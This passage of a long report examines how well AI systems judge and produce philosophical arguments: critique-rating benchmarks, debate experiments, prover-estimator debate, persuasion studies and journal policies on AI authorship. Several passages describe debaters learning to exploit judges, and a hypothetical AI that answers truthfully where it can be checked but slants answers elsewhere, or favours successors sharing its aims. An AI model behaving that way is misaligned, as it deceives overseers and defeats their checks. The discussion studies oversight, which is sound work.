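Cooper scored the critique of premise 2 at 1 and the critique of premise 1 at 0. Suppose a model scores them at 0.7 and 0.9 (all model scores here are invented). It prefers the wrong critique, so its error is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible. If it scored both at 0.9, the error would be 0.5. If it scored them at 0.95 and 0.9, the error would be 0, even though it gave a worthless critique 0.9. The measure therefore tests whether a model can pick the better of two critiques, not whether it would recognise a bad critique presented alone. A model that reverses two critiques with nearly equal human scores, such as 0.45 and 0.43, adds an error of only 0.02.

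GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080. Claude Opus 4.1's was 0.090, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Random scores gave an error of 0.173, a bit more than twice GPT-5's. Since a random judge gets about half the pairs wrong, a judge that ranked every pair backwards would have an error of about 0.35. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than chance.

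A model could do fairly well by recognising from style who wrote each critique, because the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. But the researchers also added critiques on which the best AI judges had disagreed, and some that those judges had wrongly rated highly, which made the test harder for models than a random collection would be.

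Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Developers train some models to do this, and users can often switch it on or off. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it, and no difference exceeded the margin of error. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the comparison does not show that reasoning is useless. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this longer reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy.

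Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score on it is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. A maximally good judge would score about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. This test makes up 60% of the index, and tests of decision theory and consistency make up 20% each. In the consistency test, one copy of a model might be asked how probable a claim is, and another copy how probable it is that this claim and a second one are both true. The second answer should never be higher than the first. A committee could run checks like this without knowing the correct answers.

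In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The two smaller tests can contribute at most 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on the test of judging arguments. The best models still scored well below 85 on that test, but index scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected the argument test to start saturating within about a year.

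Even reaching the ceiling would show only that a model's judgments of single critiques match those of a few experts. A committee has to combine critiques. If two critiques each refute half of the case for the valve trial, together they leave a quarter of it if they are independent, but half if they make the same point in different words. Someone also has to notice if all the good critiques target one side because nobody asked the machine to criticise the other.

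### Judging with the help of a debate

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The judge may see a flaw they would have missed alone once an opponent points it out. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The questions had known answers and concerned obscure developments in science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

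Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is modest, because more than half of it only brought people's accuracy up to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. A vote weighted by each judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. If this holds for ethics, members of a hospital committee should each write down a verdict, and how sure they are of it, before they start talking.

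AI judges were less dependable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of AI judges also deliberated after a debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Second opinions from different models therefore seem more useful than second opinions from copies of the same model.

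Debate worked better for AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which dealt with disputed factual claims. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, while AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 got 78.5% right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. In earlier experiments, debate often helped because the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. The benefit shrank when the judge could see everything, as readers of philosophical arguments usually can. In the paper's own experiments, on programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the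 judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

A judge can check a critic's claim about a program by working through the input said to break it. But when a philosopher challenges a definition of knowledge with the case of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, the philosopher can only ask whether that person seems to know the time. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their findings extend to fields without mechanical checks. They also summarise *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared four ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. Debate did best, but all four worked less well as the stronger system improved.

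None of this requires a system with goals. Carro and colleagues told the same model which side to argue, and a bare predictor could presumably argue both sides too. But developers who train debaters by rewarding them for winning give them the goal of winning, not of finding the truth. Carro and colleagues mention one such experiment, in which the judge became more accurate on mathematics but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

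### Debates on questions with no known answer

Researchers can't score a judge's accuracy on a moral dilemma if nobody knows the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, ran debates on such questions and studied the debaters instead. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, asked four models for their views several times in different words, and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording. This left 145 questions.

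In some debates, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that the researchers had told to be objective. It found the debaters more persuasive when they defended the views they had stated earlier. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those that went against the model's own view higher, particularly for clarity and relevance.

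Carro and colleagues take the result about persuasion as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have agreed with the debater's view before the debate began, since chat models learn from much the same text and often share opinions. The researchers recognise that the judge's beliefs could have affected its decisions. The experiment also had no human judges, so it cannot show whether debate would help people think better about a moral question.

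The judge also favoured whichever debater spoke second when that debater could read the other's latest turn before replying. A committee that asks a chatbot to argue for the valve trial and then to reply to that argument may therefore give the reply too much credit. It could guard against this by asking for the cases for and against separately.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also fails if the opponent can't locate the flaw. Suppose an argument against the valve trial has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So the argument probably contains a false step, but a critic who attacks any particular step is 99% likely to be wrong.

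This is a simple case of what researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones. An honest opponent may know that there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to say where. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up naturally in experiments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls it a major obstacle to designing debate rules that provably work.

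Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. A "prover" breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. An "estimator" gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

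If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it, it can't show that the estimator's low probabilities are wrong, so it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An error in the main theorem of their own paper escaped notice in an earlier version, until three of them found and fixed it.

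These rules reject some good arguments as well as bad ones. An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. A conclusion that rests on several separate reasons, most of which would be enough, can pass, but a long chain of deductions fails even if every step is true, because small doubts about each step add up. Philosophers write both kinds of argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise claims, and that seems sensible for ethics.

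A harder problem for philosophy is that the proof assumes human judgment can settle the simple question in the last step. But a debate about freedom might come down to whether someone born without legs is as unfree as someone whose government removed their legs, and the expert raters still disagreed about that after hours of discussion.

Cooper and colleagues think obfuscated arguments are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included the clarity scale. The scale should catch a critique that is too vague to interpret, but not the argument with 100 steps, because a reader could understand every step.

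### Persuasion without truth

Short arguments can mislead people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to persuade quiz takers to choose particular answers. It was more persuasive than humans who stood to earn a bonus, both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for a wrong one.

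Carro and colleagues (2026) found something similar with an AI judge. They told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about a topic and then had it question a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. The judge's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one. The human participants' accuracy hardly changed after they heard from a single adviser. They may have followed good and bad advice equally often, or ignored both.

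Results from quizzes and short exchanges may not apply to philosophy. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues point out in *This House Debates AI* that most studies of AI persuasion have used single messages or compared models with weak human opponents. A trained philosopher who spends 15 minutes on each critique, as Cooper's raters sometimes did, is probably harder to mislead than someone answering a quiz.

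A committee could measure how easily its members are swayed by an AI system's arguments. Half would read the best case the system can write for the trial, and the other half would read its best case against. If each half was convinced by what it read, the members would know that how convincing they find the system's arguments is very weak evidence about whether the trial is wrong.

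## How philosophers have used AI in their research

Philosophers who describe how they use AI often give it tasks whose results they can check themselves. A few have had models write whole papers.

### Finding sources, checking drafts and doing the mathematics

Stephen Butterfill, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, described everyday uses of AI to his colleagues in a ten-minute talk, *AI in Philosophy Research* (2026). He uses it to search for sources beyond the familiar journals and authors, to turn recorded talks and handwritten notes into prose, and to suggest what a referee's baffling comment might mean. He doesn't find it useful for writing or summarising. To check a draft, he works through one source with the model as an example, then has an agent repeat the check for all the others and list the results by priority. He can look up each alleged mistake, but he won't learn of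 any that the agent missed. By his figures, subscriptions to a top model and two literature-search tools cost at least £1,200 a year.

In Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026), two philosophers invited colleagues to try PhilLit, an AI tool that searches the literature on a question and writes a review of it. General chatbots sometimes cite works that don't exist, whereas PhilLit is supposed to provide verified citations, according to Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*. Users would still have to judge whether the review describes those works fairly, and they would struggle to notice an important omission unless they already knew the field.

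Even simple checks do not always happen. The Prindle Post (2026) discusses Ognjen Arandjelović's critique of a Journal of Medical Ethics article about a sports event that permits doping. Arandjelović questioned the article's references and proposed that editors check references before publication. The referees and editors had missed the doubtful references, whatever produced them.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, used ChatGPT Pro to help him put parts of a theory he was developing into mathematics that went beyond his training. The theory is in population ethics, which compares futures that contain different people or different numbers of people. On his "saturation view", variety is valuable in itself, so each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that the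 model had helped him enormously with formal philosophy.

MacAskill may not be able to check all the mathematics, but a mathematician could. MacAskill is still the best judge of whether a formula expresses what he meant. For example, if each further copy of a life adds half as much value as the one before, a trillion copies are together worth less than twice as much as one. He can decide whether he accepts that result without being able to prove that it follows from the formula.

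### Letting a model write the paper

Kevin Scharp and Benjamin Levinstein at the University of Illinois set out to build a system that chooses a topic, does the research and writes a publishable paper at the push of a button, according to Turner (2025) in *Deep Thinking in an Age of Artificial Thought*. The system makes more than 50 separate calls to AI systems, but in May 2025 Scharp admitted that they had not yet achieved this aim. If such a system worked as intended, no person would check its work until the paper was finished, and by then an early misreading of the literature could have affected every later step.

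Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, kept more of the work for himself. In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article under his name that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest. He compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. Because Goldstein set the goals, his method resembles the arrangement in which people choose the questions for a system with no goals of its own, although Claude is a chat model with a trained character.

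Publication in a good journal would normally be evidence of quality, but the editors knew how Goldstein had produced the article. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that they published it to start a debate. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), counts more than 340 comments on Goldstein's account of the experiment. Many critics found the article wordy, complicated and clumsy, which Svensson says is not a new problem in philosophy.

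Opinions differ widely on how good the models are. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers as better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, quoted in Downes's *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag* (2026), says that with a little human guidance a model can produce, in a few hours, the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish. Both could be right, because a professional who guides a model can choose a promising thesis and throw away bad drafts.

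These are impressions, though, and nobody wrote the same papers without AI for comparison. Reports like these are good evidence of what philosophers use AI for, what drawbacks they encounter and how it fails. To find out whether it improves their work, researchers would have to assign topics to philosophers, let a random half of them use AI, and have referees mark the papers without knowing which ones were written with it.

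### How much AI text reaches the journals

For *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, ran AI-detection software on nearly 12,000 papers published from 2021 to 2026. He estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance.

He set the software's threshold so that it falsely flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which came out before ChatGPT. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about one of the 12 percentage points. They could account for more if philosophers have started to write like the chatbots they use.

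The 12% figure includes any text that seems to have passed through a model, so it is a poor measure of how much philosophical thinking people have delegated. It would include a paper that a philosopher wrote in Portuguese and had a model translate, but not a paper whose main argument she took from a chatbot and wrote up in her own words.

Weinberg (2026) writes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, describes their quality as dubious, but expects AI systems to eventually drive a significant share of philosophical research and welcomes this.

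Some referees also seem to have delegated their reviews to AI. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a doctoral student whose paper was rejected by a well-known journal. The student at first appreciated both referees' comments, including one very detailed set, but later suspected that AI had written one of the reports. If one model writes a paper and another referees it, the journal may publish an argument that no person has judged.

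### What the journals allow

In August 2026, after the argument about Goldstein's article, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* prohibited AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* gives the reasoning that Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared. Journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. This is a sensible reason for a journal, but it does not imply that machine-written arguments are bad. It also doesn't apply to, for example, a hospital committee that wants help with the ethics of pig experiments, because the committee doesn't need to identify talented researchers.

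Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that readers have better reason to take a text seriously if a respected colleague chose the words than if the colleague merely approved a model's words. This matters most to readers who are deciding what to read or can't check the argument.

Other journals' rules vary. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that the journal *Ethics* does not accept AI systems as authors, requires authors to disclose AI use, and can treat unacknowledged text or objections from a model as plagiarism. Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* is stricter. Authors must confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations of a manuscript, and the journal may publicly retract articles that break this rule. A philosopher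 who cites a paper she found through a search like Butterfill's might break it.

Such rules depend largely on authors' honesty. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, points out that publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI help, although disclosure harms their reputations, especially when the help was substantial. Goldstein disclosed everything and some of his colleagues were furious, though an author who said nothing might have escaped notice. Editors of several leading journals plan to discuss a common response at a conference in New York in April 2027.

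### Whether philosophy is about collecting truths

Goldstein justifies his method by its results. Svensson quotes him as saying that his goal is to discover new, important truths, and that good use of AI increases the number of them that people discover. Dan Kaufman, a retired philosopher, rejects this way of thinking about the subject. In August 2026 Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on the blog Leiter Reports, argued roughly as follows:

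1. Philosophers have disagreed for millennia about every significant question in their subject, and theories that someone has supposedly refuted keep coming back.
2. So philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths" that everyone accepts.
3. So it is a mistake to judge philosophical work by what it adds to such a pile, as people judge a cure for cancer by whether it works.

Kaufman thinks philosophy is much like literature, so it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them. He also doubts that software can help anyone understand beauty or obligation if it cannot feel or care about anything. He complains that philosophers who work alone with a chatbot give up the conversation with colleagues that he considers essential to philosophy.

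The philosopher David Wallace replied that the first premise relies on a biased selection. Philosophy once included the questions of whether matter consists of atoms and whether living things must have had a designer. Such questions moved into separate sciences once researchers made lasting progress on them, and philosophy kept the unsettled ones. Wallace added that the rejection of slavery might count as a lasting moral result. Kaufman answered that he would not credit philosophers with that result, and that a moral consensus can quickly reverse.

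Wallace's examples show that long disagreement is weak evidence that a question has no answer. But settling the question about atoms required experiments and observations, which a system that only produces arguments could not have supplied. The rejection of slavery is a better comparison for moral philosophy, and the two still disagree about how much argument contributed to it.

A.B. Jimenez-Cordero argued in the same thread that AI could be useful even if philosophy never settles the big questions. Philosophers know which arguments cause trouble for which theories of the mind, even if they may not know which theory is correct. Behaviourism, for example, roughly identifies pain with a tendency to behave in certain ways. Hilary Putnam objected by imagining "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at finding such objections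 because much of the work consists of trying one after another until one succeeds. Recognising a successful objection may be harder than Jimenez-Cordero assumes, as the invalid counterexamples in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment suggest.

Another commenter suggested that AI could find "smaller truths", such as that one view has an unexpected consequence or conflicts with another. The argument about infants and pigs provides an example, because people can agree that it raises a problem for one defence of the experiments and still disagree about the experiments themselves. The commenter then posed a dilemma for Kaufman: either philosophy lacks even these smaller truths, in which case it seems to be a game like chess, or it contains some, in which case it is hard to see why a capable AI could not help to find them.

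Kaufman wrote later in the thread that he does not deny that philosophy makes progress, only that it makes the sort of progress many of his colleagues imagine. He could accept the smaller truths and still insist that much of philosophy's value lies elsewhere. This seems right, but it is no longer a reason to refuse a machine's help in finding the smaller truths.

The participants were partly answering different questions. Wallace asked whether the value of *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, lies mostly in its effect on readers or in Dennett's process of writing it. If it lies in the effect, AI could do philosophy by producing equally good books, which Wallace thinks it definitely cannot do yet. Another participant, Mitchell-Yellin, replied that a work can have one kind of value for its author and another for its readers. An author may refuse AI help because she wants to work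 the problem out herself, while a reader may not care how she wrote the book. The hospital committee is mainly in the reader's position, though its members may also need to understand the reasons for their decision.

Mathematicians have had a similar dispute. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal.

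A pseudonymous commenter in the same thread argued at length that a machine can have a place in philosophical inquiry without being a philosopher. Someone else ran the comment through Pangram, a commercial detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. The commenter replied that even if the detector was right, that did not make any of the comment's sentences false or its inferences invalid. That is true, but authorship can still matter when choosing what to read. The thread had 49 numbered responses, and a reader without time for all of them might reasonably have started with those that a person had taken the trouble to write.

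## Grounds for trusting philosophical conclusions produced by machines

A hospital committee can accept a machine's conclusion about the valve trial because its members have checked the argument or because they trust the machine. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, call the first learning by "inspiration" and the second learning by deference. In their example, two friends, Rahij and Sonja, are deciding whether to go for a walk. Sonja relies on Rahij if he tells her that it is raining, but on her own eyes if he points at the window and she looks.

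A machine can inspire people to find a flaw in an argument whether or not it believes or means anything. Suppose Rahij often jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke prompts her to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake that he didn't know about. Landes and colleagues add that she could have learned the same thing from a text-to-speech program whose gibberish happened to sound like the joke.

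But people can only learn this way what they have the patience and ability to check. Trust also still matters a little, since Sonja would laugh off Rahij's question about her statistics but recheck them if a colleague trained in statistics asked the same thing. A committee with 200 machine-written arguments about pigs similarly needs some reason to think they are worth reading before it checks any of them.

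### Statements that nobody answers for

Robert Sparrow, who objected to Adam's use of the moral advice app, has since developed a general argument against taking a machine's word for anything. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reason roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it with reasons and to act in line with it.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
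3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it prints.
4. So machines assert nothing, and their outputs alone give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. He imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but does not grab a favourite toy and run. The child does not really mean the words, because he does not grasp what they commit him to.

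Sparrow and Flenady's view still allows people to use what machines produce, since someone can vouch for a machine and others can then rely on that person. They think this happens so routinely that we rarely notice it. The person who vouches remains responsible. If she is wrong, her reliance on the machine may excuse her, but it does not justify what she claimed.

Instruments are a problem for the argument as stated. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. He accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell. The squawk seems to give her a reason to believe something, although the parrot is not answerable for what it squawks. Sparrow and Flenady would say that the listener supplies the reason, since she noticed the correlation and must answer for relying on it. They may be right, but she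 still has good evidence. They also concede that a person can vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has observed it to be reliable over time.

This concession is hard to use in philosophy because there are no known answers to check a machine's conclusions against. The lack of a track record seems a bigger problem than the lack of a speaker who takes responsibility for the conclusions. A bishop who is publicly accountable for his views on animals can still be wrong, though the risk to his reputation gives him a reason to be careful.

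The testimony gap does not affect arguments that people check, because they can assert the premises themselves and take responsibility for them. Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's sentences have no conceptual content, but a reader who understands the words can supply it, as Sonja did with the gibberish.

On their account, a system without goals is even further from asserting anything than an agent is. They point out that ChatGPT can write that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. An AI agent that can book flights or drive a car acts on some of its output, although they would still deny that anyone can hold it responsible. A system that only predicts text acts on none of its output, so people have to answer for all of it.

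Others are more willing to treat machines as sources. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, models AI systems as testifiers by analogy, much as scientists use one system to model another. That approach could use what philosophers know about trusting witnesses without settling whether a program asserts anything. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) holds that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because they are demonstrably reliable. But he thinks people should treat their outputs as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgment.

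Suppose a committee member thinks there is a 20% chance that the valve trial is wrong. A system that answers correctly 70% of the time, whether or not the trial is wrong, then outputs that the trial is wrong. If she adopted the system's verdict, her estimate would rise to 70%. If she combines the verdict with her earlier estimate, her odds rise from 1:4 to 7:12, a probability of about 37%. To do this she needs to know the system's accuracy, which nobody has measured in philosophy.

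### Knowledge without understanding

Even if a system had proved reliable, deferring to it on moral questions might be a mistake. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, starts by noting that it seems fine to take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but odd to take her word that eating them is wrong. The puzzle is why you should turn down her word if it could give you knowledge.

Hills thinks people feel that they should make up their own minds about moral questions because a friend's word can pass on the knowledge that something is wrong, but usually not an understanding of why. The scarcity of reliable moral experts can't be the whole explanation, in her view, because the same doubts about reliability apply to people's own moral judgment. Understanding, on the account that Semler borrowed from her, consists of abilities, and people acquire abilities such as swimming through practice rather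 than just by being told how.

A committee that knows that the valve trial is wrong but not why will not know how to judge the surgeons' next proposal if it is for a trial on dogs, or one in which the pigs never wake from the anaesthetic. Hills also thinks that actions have moral worth only if the person does them for the reasons that make them right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for those reasons.

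A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), replies that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal, but not bad. That seems correct. A committee that learns from a reliable source that the trial is wrong can then look for the reasons, and will at least know which conclusion it is trying to explain. Hills herself accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising the subtler kinds. Jones thinks he should believe the women who point them out, even when he can't see the sexism himself.

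Paulina Sliwa goes further and denies that anything is wrong with moral deference as such. Some of the standard examples seem odd, she says, because they concern disputed questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, where nobody could expect to find a reliable source. Deferring on any other disputed question would be just as odd. Her explanation applies well to philosophical research, where the disputed questions are the ones people would most like to delegate. It also suggests that deferring to a machine would seem less odd if people had good evidence that it was reliable.

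Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the explanation from understanding but keeps a moderate version of the pessimism. According to Landes and colleagues, she thinks people owe it to their community to exercise their own moral judgment, because everyone shares the work of finding and correcting the community's mistakes. This worry is more serious for machines than for human advisers. If a thousand hospital committees defer to one wise professor, other professors can still object, but if those professors consult the same machine as the committees, there may be nobody left to notice its mistakes.

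Deference and understanding may also conflict less than they seem to. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can give people moral understanding. A chat system could explain its verdict, answer questions about it, and then ask the committee what follows for dogs. Landes and colleagues favour "Socratic" advisers of this sort. They warn that if a machine stopped working, people who had relied on it for verdicts would be no better at moral reasoning than before, and might be worse.

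Their aim, however, is to make people more moral, which is not the aim of research. A philosopher who wants to know whether pigs have rights could reasonably accept a reliable answer now and work out the reasons later. Hills's argument therefore counts more against acting on a bare moral verdict than against believing one, and it hardly applies to questions about time or probability. The most important question for research is whether anyone could show that a machine's philosophical answers are reliable.

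### Having each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and not on whether their conclusions seem right.
2. Developers modify the AIs to score better, until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which becomes better still.
4. Each new generation then grades the one after it.

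This depends on people and AIs being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The blogger finds this plausible, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a celebrated moral philosopher, was doing very good work than to work at his level. But they may lose this ability at some stage. In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The experiments on judging arguments give his doubt some support, because even experts sometimes disagreed after hours of discussion.

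Small faults could also build up. Suppose each generation of AIs has a 95% chance of passing on the philosophers' intended standards. After ten generations, the chance that those standards have survived is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The last AIs might write superbly by their own graders' standards, and the philosophers who started the process would be unable to judge the work well enough to object.

It is also hard to grade reasoning without grading conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog allows that a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, is evidence of bad reasoning. But graders in a slave-owning society might have marked down an argument for abolition because they thought its conclusion was clearly wrong. Even perfect grading might not lead to a single answer, since the best possible Kantian might reason exactly as well as the best possible utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog admits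 this but hopes that enough skill would reveal which moral theories are true, as enough skill in biology reveals that evolution is true.

The ladder is somewhat safer if the systems have no goals. An AI that wanted its successors to share its aims could give higher marks to those that did, whereas a grader without goals would have no reason to. But developers would still select the systems that impress the graders, so the systems could become persuasive without becoming right, even if nobody intended it.

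### Choosing methods by their results elsewhere

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that relies less on anyone's ability to grade philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the AI that did best, or combine the answers of the best few.

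Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, but recognises that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not work best for questions that can't be checked. Ethics, for instance, may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The blogger replies that good training might improve intuitions too. For example, people often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent AI might not have that bias.

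The test also could not distinguish between two AIs that reason identically except that one gives more weight to the thought that it is wrong to use a creature merely as a means. They would make the same weather forecasts and prove the same theorems, but they might disagree about the valve trial. The plan looks better for the parts of philosophy that resemble science and mathematics, such as the question of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Skill at mathematics and coding barely predicted how well models did on the *MoReBench* test of moral reasoning, which is a discouraging sign for using the plan in ethics.

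Developers could bring the test closer to philosophy by using old philosophical questions that now have answers, such as whether matter is made of atoms. They might train AIs only on texts written before anyone had good evidence either way, and see which way of reasoning came closest to the truth. But physicists settled that question by experiment, so success might show only that a method is good at anticipating experiments.

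Shulman's plan benefits more than the ladder does from using a system without goals. An agent that wanted to stop animal research would have a reason to answer accurately wherever people could check, so that they would trust it, and to slant its answers wherever they could not. Its good record in physics would then be poor evidence that its answers in ethics were right. A system that really had no goals would have no such reason, and people would only have to worry about whether methods that worked on checkable questions also worked on uncheckable ones.

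### When several systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting different AIs on the questions where their answers converge. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Take three systems that each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, then:

- all three are right 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of the time,
- all three are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time,
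- so they agree 37% of the time, and when they agree they are right 34.3 ÷ 37, or about 93%, of the time.

If they share all their errors, they always agree, and they are right only 70% of the time. Consulting the second and third systems adds nothing. In between, suppose that on some share of the questions a common influence makes all three give the same answer, still right 70% of the time, and that they answer the rest independently:

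| Share of questions with a common influence | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 93% |
| 10% | 43% | 87% |
| 50% | 69% | 76% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

On questions without known answers, people can observe only how often the systems agree (the middle column), and frequent agreement could mean either that the systems are excellent or that they share a bias. Three systems with independent errors that were each right 88% of the time would agree on 68% of questions, almost the same as in the third row. But when they agreed, they would be right more than 99% of the time, instead of 76%.

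Agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be right. If three systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly only 40% of the time, and their errors are independent, they are right just 23% of the time when they all agree. Accuracy could be this low on moral questions where most of the text they were trained on is mistaken.

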